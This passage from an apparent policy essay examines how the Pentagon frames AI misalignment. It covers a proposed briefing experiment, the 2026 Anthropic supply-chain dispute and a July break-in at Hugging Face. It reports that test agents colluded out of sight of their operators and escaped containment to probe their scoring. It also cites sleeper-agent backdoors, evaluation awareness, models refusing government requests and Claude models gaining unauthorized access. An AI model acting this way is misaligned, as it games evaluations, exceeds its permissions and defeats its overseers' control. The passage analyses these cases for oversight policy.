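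The survey refers to alignment by name, both in one of its 20 broad categories, "Scalable oversight and alignment techniques," and in its introduction, which lists alignment among the technical challenges specific to AI. Its definition of importance doesn't require an adversary. The new label therefore covers the non-adversarial core, at least in the full document.

The executive summary, however, does not use the word "alignment," although its table includes scheming. It identifies eight areas that respondents considered highly important but too hard to address with $10 million. Some are security engineering, such as protecting supply chains. The rest concern a deeper understanding of models, including how to extract information that a model has learned but does not output. The entry for larger programs lasting two to five years in the summary's table of recommendations lists only cyber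 and infrastructure security. An official who followed that entry would fund protection against intruders and could leave out the research most likely to detect a goal that nobody deliberately put in the model.

### An experiment on the translation itself

None of these studies tests whether defense readers who accept the reliability argument come to understand that a model can go wrong without an enemy causing it. Researchers could test this with methods they already use.

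Researchers would recruit program managers, test engineers, security officers and commanders, and randomly give each person one of four short briefings. The first three would describe misalignment in terms of reliability, manipulation and backdoors, respectively. The fourth would explain in plain terms how training can produce the wrong goal. Each briefing would include a request for the same test of the same model.

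Participants would say how concerned they were and whether they would pay for the test. The researchers would then tell them that investigators had proved nobody had tampered with the model, and ask again. Suppose support for the test fell from 85 to 34 percent among those who read the manipulation briefing, and from 75 to 60 percent among those who read the reliability briefing. Initial support would have been higher with the manipulation briefing, but only 40 percent of it would have remained, compared with 80 percent for the reliability briefing.

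To cover the remaining features of misalignment, researchers could ask participants what 3,000 clean trials prove about a new situation, and whether a more capable version of a system with the wrong goal would be safer or more dangerous. Test engineers could write a test plan for a simulated drone with a fault like the coin agent's. The researchers would then count how many plans varied something that had stayed constant in training, which would show whether the briefing had changed the engineers' work as well as their opinions.

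The researchers would need about 150 people for each briefing, or 600 in all, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between 60 and 75 percent. That is more than twice the number of cadets in the West Point study, but less than a third of the personnel in the Israeli study. They would need more people to compare program managers with security officers, or to check reliably for the kind of anger the climate researchers found. They should also question participants again after several months, because officials often write requirements long after they hear a briefing.

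## How the Pentagon responded in 2026

Two events in 2026 showed how a defense institution responds to arguments like these. In the first, the AI company Anthropic told the Pentagon that frontier AI was too unreliable for one kind of military use, and the Pentagon labeled the company a threat to its supply chain. In the second, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company without any enemy directing them.

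### Two arguments in one dispute

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Judge Rita Lin sets out the history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms for military use had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In fall 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses." Hegseth's January strategy extended that condition to all AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

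On February 26, Anthropic's chief executive publicly defended the company's restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, giving a different reason for each. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values, an objection that applies even if the model works perfectly. On weapons, he wrote that today "frontier AI systems are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons." He accepted that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defense, and said the department had not taken up his offer of joint research to make the systems more reliable.

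The argument about weapons doesn't depend on an enemy, but it omits the other features of misalignment. Amodei did not say that a model could pass its tests and still have the wrong goal. The word "today" also suggests that progress will solve the problem, but progress may not correct a wrong goal. Anthropic came closer to the original concern in private emails, where it warned that Claude might collect "more information about U.S. persons than the user intended."

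Lin lists as undisputed that language models can produce responses that "diverge from the goals of the people that trained them," and that the risk rises when models act with little supervision. A federal court record therefore recognizes the core problem of misalignment, which requires no adversary, and the Pentagon did not contest it.

The Pentagon contested Anthropic's right to set limits. At a meeting on February 24, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities," but said that other vendors would never hold "any veto power" over the department. His spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that month that the department did not want AI weapons "that operate without human involvement," according to WFMD, a local station. An official could agree with what Amodei wrote about reliability and still refuse to let a supplier make it a contract term.

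Emil Michael, an undersecretary and the department's technology chief, had a practical reason to refuse. He said that at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide, which would leave little time to call. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) replied that operational decisions belong to the military and that his two exceptions concerned only "high-level usage areas." Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy.

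### From a contract dispute to a supply-chain risk

Hegseth gave Anthropic until February 27 to accept his terms. He said that if it didn't, he would either label the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated Claude as essential to it.

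On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave some, including the Defense Department, six months to phase them out. Defense Secretary Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Both men accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the military, and neither mentioned a technical fault in Claude.

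Michael then made the technical case in a four-page memorandum he signed on March 2. He wrote that AI models are "acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a war. He also warned of "drift," in which Claude could get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. He argued that the department would be operating a "black box controlled by a hostile party," with possible "hidden biases or backdoors." His evidence of hostility was mostly Anthropic's contract terms, its statements to the press and an executive's question about how the military had used Claude in an operation.

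Two days later, Michael wrote in an email to Amodei about the latest contract wording, "I think we are very close here." The military was also relying on Claude in the war with Iran. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that Central Command used Claude to generate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

### How training became the threat

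Much of Michael's memorandum did not hold up in the lawsuit. Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot see the military's prompts or change a model after delivery, and the government did not rebut it. A deployed model is static and can only be updated by replacing it completely with a new version, which the department and outside cloud providers test before the military uses it. The government eventually backed away from the claim about backdoor access and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

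Anthropic still controlled how it trained Claude before delivery, and the government shifted its argument from suspected sabotage on the battlefield to suspected sabotage during training. In court filings, it warned that the company could "preemptively and surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model in advance" to reflect its own moral and policy judgments.

The Pentagon had some grounds for concern about how Claude would behave. According to the PJ Media opinion article *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), the appeals court record describes Claude refusing some government requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages about violence. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had a similar problem in 2025 because it was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix it.

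The Pentagon and Anthropic were both concerned with reliability, which the Pentagon defines as dependably doing the job and dependably avoiding undesirable behavior. The Pentagon feared that a model would refuse legitimate work, and so fail the first half of the definition. Anthropic's argument about weapons relied on the second half, because the company feared that a model would do things it shouldn't.

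The fear of hidden training is also technically sound. Models that Anthropic deliberately trained as sleeper agents kept their planted behavior through safety training, and Banerjee and Aarne had listed AI company executives among the people who might corrupt a model. Lin noted that the department never explained why its pre-deployment tests would miss drift or hidden biases. An alignment researcher could have answered that a model may recognize when it is being tested and behave differently, which is called evaluation awareness.

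But that answer applies to every supplier's models, so an office that accepted it would ask all suppliers for better tests. The department instead treated a general weakness in testing as a matter of one company's loyalty. It told the court that it could not trust Anthropic, citing the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press."

### Two courts and two definitions

Hegseth had used two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9. The statutes define the source of a supply-chain risk differently.

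| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it | Deny, disrupt or otherwise manipulate the technology's operation |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Decision | Designation unlawful, August 27 | Designation upheld 2–1, September 25 |

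Lin blocked the government's actions in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims in August. She found that officials had punished the company for its public criticism, denied it a fair process and broken the statute's rules. She saw no articulable basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model. She noted that the government was discussing work with Anthropic on its newer model, Mythos, which made little sense if officials feared sabotage. But she accepted that the department could choose another vendor.

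The appeals court was more deferential from the start, declining in April to suspend the designation while the case went on. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military purchasing during a war.

The federal court based its September ruling on how Anthropic trains Claude. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as noting that, by Anthropic's own admission, "the company encodes restrictions into Claude." Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to keep it from performing national security work. The majority had "no reason to doubt" the company's noble intentions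 but held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued that her colleagues had stretched the word "manipulate."

*Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, published by The Vanguard USA, reports that Anthropic's petition quotes the majority as reading "otherwise manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control." Every developer arranges a model's behavior by training it. Anthropic objects that under this reading the statute "presumptively reaches every government contractor." A developer that publishes what its model will refuse may also be providing evidence that can be used against it.

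Under the ruling, the law can apply without a malicious enemy, but it still concerns what a person might deliberately do to a model. Misalignment can arise without any such act. The coin agent's developers set up its training but did not choose its goal, and they would have been surprised to learn what it was. A department that looks for manipulation will find a vendor's announced restrictions more easily than an unintended goal like the coin agent's.

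The Pentagon's supporters can make their case without calling anyone hostile. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) stressed the "operational uncertainty" that arises when a vendor keeps control over lawful military uses. A commander does need to know whether a tool will work. The department could reduce that uncertainty by requiring vendors to disclose what their models refuse to do, testing models on the lawful tasks it cares about and keeping a second supplier ready.

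Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on October 13. Former CIA director Leon Panetta and other former security officials supported the request (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). A Trump-aligned think tank opposed it, citing Anthropic's own statements about the threats that frontier models pose (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*).

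On November 18, the government opposed rehearing, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear the case. As December began, the Pentagon could still exclude Claude from its own systems and its contractors' defense work, but the September ruling did not bar other agencies from using it.

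### More vendors without more testing

Before May 1, the department could use only one company's frontier models on its most highly classified networks. That day it raised the number of companies to eight. None of the new agreements was with Anthropic. Having several suppliers protects the military if one company refuses a task, and CNAS had recommended at least two suppliers so that one model could check another.

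Kane and Chaudhry write that the Pentagon did not expand its evaluation infrastructure, staff or legal capacity to match the longer list of companies. If each company releases four models a year and the department has 30 days to field each one, testers would have to evaluate 32 models a year instead of four, with between two and three evaluations under way at any time.

More suppliers also make it more likely that at least one model has a hidden fault. If each of eight models independently has a 5 percent chance of one, the probability that at least one has a fault is about 34 percent (1 − 0.95⁸). Each fault would affect fewer users than a fault in a single shared model, but someone would still have to find it.

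In June, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which made assurance one of four pillars of national security AI. It calls for AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable." That wording still covers the core of misalignment, which is a model departing from its operators' intent without an attacker causing it. But according to Kane and Chaudhry, the memorandum named no office to do the assurance work and directed no money to it, while requiring the military to deploy new models within a month.

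### Fitness for purpose

In The Cipher Brief, a former chief AI officer of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite imagery and maps, proposed a different answer to the Anthropic dispute. *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI* calls for tests that move "beyond general 'alignment' and into statistical reality." Testers would score a model's accuracy under the conditions of a particular mission and approve it only for that use, so a model that writes good summaries would not automatically qualify to choose targets.

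The essay's title refers to a film in which a Soviet captain switches off the safety features on his torpedoes. They miss the submarine he is hunting, home in on the nearest large source of sound and sink his own ship. The torpedoes work exactly as programmed, without any enemy tampering. The scene is fictional, but it illustrates a badly specified objective better than most of the real accidents that advocates cite.

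There is good reason to test AI systems separately for each use. Kane and Chaudhry cite a benchmark on which frontier models gave false answers to between 27 and 85 percent of short factual questions, depending on the model and the task. A commander would learn little about any one of those tasks from a single grade for "alignment". The former official also wants specialized tools that "only do what you ask" to do the work, with general models limited to coordinating it. A narrow tool has fewer opportunities to pursue an unintended goal.

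Approving AI separately for each use would be expensive. By the rule of three, testers would need more than 1.1 million trials without a failure to show, with 95 percent confidence for each use, that the Pentagon's 378 known uses of AI each fail no more than 0.1 percent of the time. They would have to repeat many of those trials whenever a supplier replaced its model.

To tell whether a model had learned the right goal, testers would also have to move whatever corresponds to the coin in each mission.

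The former official also argues that "high-quality, high-performing AI" is the safest AI. This is true for ordinary errors but not for an AI with the wrong goal, so any statistics used in place of "alignment" would have to cover the pattern and severity of failures as well as accuracy. Still, neither the former official nor Amodei would trust today's general models with autonomous targeting. The former official reached that view by asking what the models had been trained and tested to do.

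### A break-in that no enemy directed

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, disclosed on July 16 that someone had attacked its systems. Four days later, OpenAI found that its AI agents had probably done it, according to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). The agents had been taking a test of their hacking ability, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face.

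METR, the evaluation group, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked.

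This incident is the closest thing in 2026 to a public demonstration of what alignment researchers had been describing. Hundreds of agents organized to find out how they were being scored, using means their operators had not intended, and no attacker was involved. Their skill made the failure worse, since less capable agents could not have broken in. Their coordination also distinguishes the incident from a missile leaving its test range, a comparison an officer might make because OpenAI had asked the agents to hack and they hit the wrong target.

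Anthropic had this problem too. Its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* referred to three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. These incidents raised concerns about what models would do without permission, whereas the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic had been about what the company might secretly train Claude to refuse.

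### Breakout, cyberattack or insider threat

Defense One, which covers the military, published *July’s breakout at OpenAI was far more complex than initially realized* (Croxton, 2026) in its section on threats. The article described hundreds of agents that escaped their containers, disguised their actions and even sacrificed themselves. The word "breakout" presents the event as a failure of containment and makes clear that the danger came from inside the laboratory, although the language of sacrifice might lead readers to imagine soldiers.

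Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy described such incidents as crimes. "These AI agents are committing cyberattacks," Hawley said, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. Their bill would apply computer crime law to operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. Developers would be liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions. Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that the liability would be both criminal and civil.

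This approach does not depend on a foreign enemy, and it bases a developer's duty on what its agents can do. Hawley wants to treat agents as products, so a company could not excuse an attack by saying nobody had ordered it. But the bill covers only hacking. A military planning model that pursued the wrong goal but stayed within its authorized systems would not break any computer crime law.

Lawmakers who deal with the Pentagon emphasized threats from people, including spies. In September, Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand introduced the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. The bill would create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors, according to Vincent's *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026) says companies would have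 to report their defenses against insiders, theft and tampering, and incidents such as espionage, sabotage and manipulation.

The bill has one provision broad enough to cover the July break-in. Contractors would have 72 hours to report any "incident or development" that presents an acute national security risk, whatever its cause. But a company can't report an incident until it notices it, and OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to work out that its agents were probably responsible. The provision grew out of a bill that Gillibrand introduced in June, before the break-in.

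On October 7, Banks wrote to Hegseth about the risk of a malicious insider stealing a model's weights or installing a backdoor in it. IANS's *US senator warns of China threat in military AI models* reports that Banks singled out China and cited the conviction of a former Google engineer, apparently the same case that Rosenblatt and Berg had used. Banks did not identify any new espionage at the Pentagon's suppliers in the letter.

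| Speaker | Description of the danger | Does it require an enemy? | Proposed response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael, June | Models with "weaponization potential" | Yes, someone to use the weapon | Greater care by companies |
| Croxton, September | Agents that escape their containers | No | None; a news report |
| Banks and Gillibrand, September | Insiders, theft and tampering | Mostly | Reports to the Pentagon |
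| Hawley and Murphy, October | Cyberattacks by companies' products | No | Criminal and civil liability |
| Banks, October | Chinese spies and planted backdoors | Yes | Counterintelligence |

Michael's remark is the only one from a Pentagon official, and he made it a month before the break-in. *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* (Stassis, 2026) reports that he was worried about "cyber weapons" such as Mythos. That is a worry about the wrong people using a model, but OpenAI's agents did damage while their own developers were using them.

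None of these descriptions uses the word "misalignment." Hawley and Murphy's bill keeps more of the idea than the Pentagon-focused proposals, because a prosecutor would not have to show that an enemy was behind the agent's actions. Public reporting through November gives little sign that the Pentagon changed its tests or contracts because of the break-in. The 30-day deadline, the longer list of vendors and the memorandum on assurance all came before the break-in.

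### How much two cases can show

The Anthropic dispute is a poor test of the reliability argument because so much else was happening. The country was at war, the president called the company "radical left," and its chief executive had to apologize for the tone of a leaked message about the Pentagon. If Lin is right that officials retaliated against a critic, they might have treated any outspoken supplier the same way, whatever its argument. If the appeals court majority is right, the cause was Anthropic's refusal to accept the department's terms.

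On either account, the department rejected a supplier's attempt to limit its customer on the grounds that frontier AI is too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, but it did not reject the claim about reliability itself. Pistillo and Stix had instead asked the department to set its own failure limits. Officials might have responded better to that argument, but the dispute did not test it.

The July break-in is better evidence about language than about policy. When agents misbehaved with no enemy involved, legislators and journalists used terms such as hacking and escape, while senators who oversee the Pentagon continued to write about insiders and China. Four months is a short time for a large department to change its testing rules, and the Pentagon may have made changes in classified programs or private contract talks. Congress had not passed either bill. If the Banks and Gillibrand bill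 becomes law, Pentagon officials will have to write regulations for it and decide whether a supplier must report an agent that leaves its test environment on its own.
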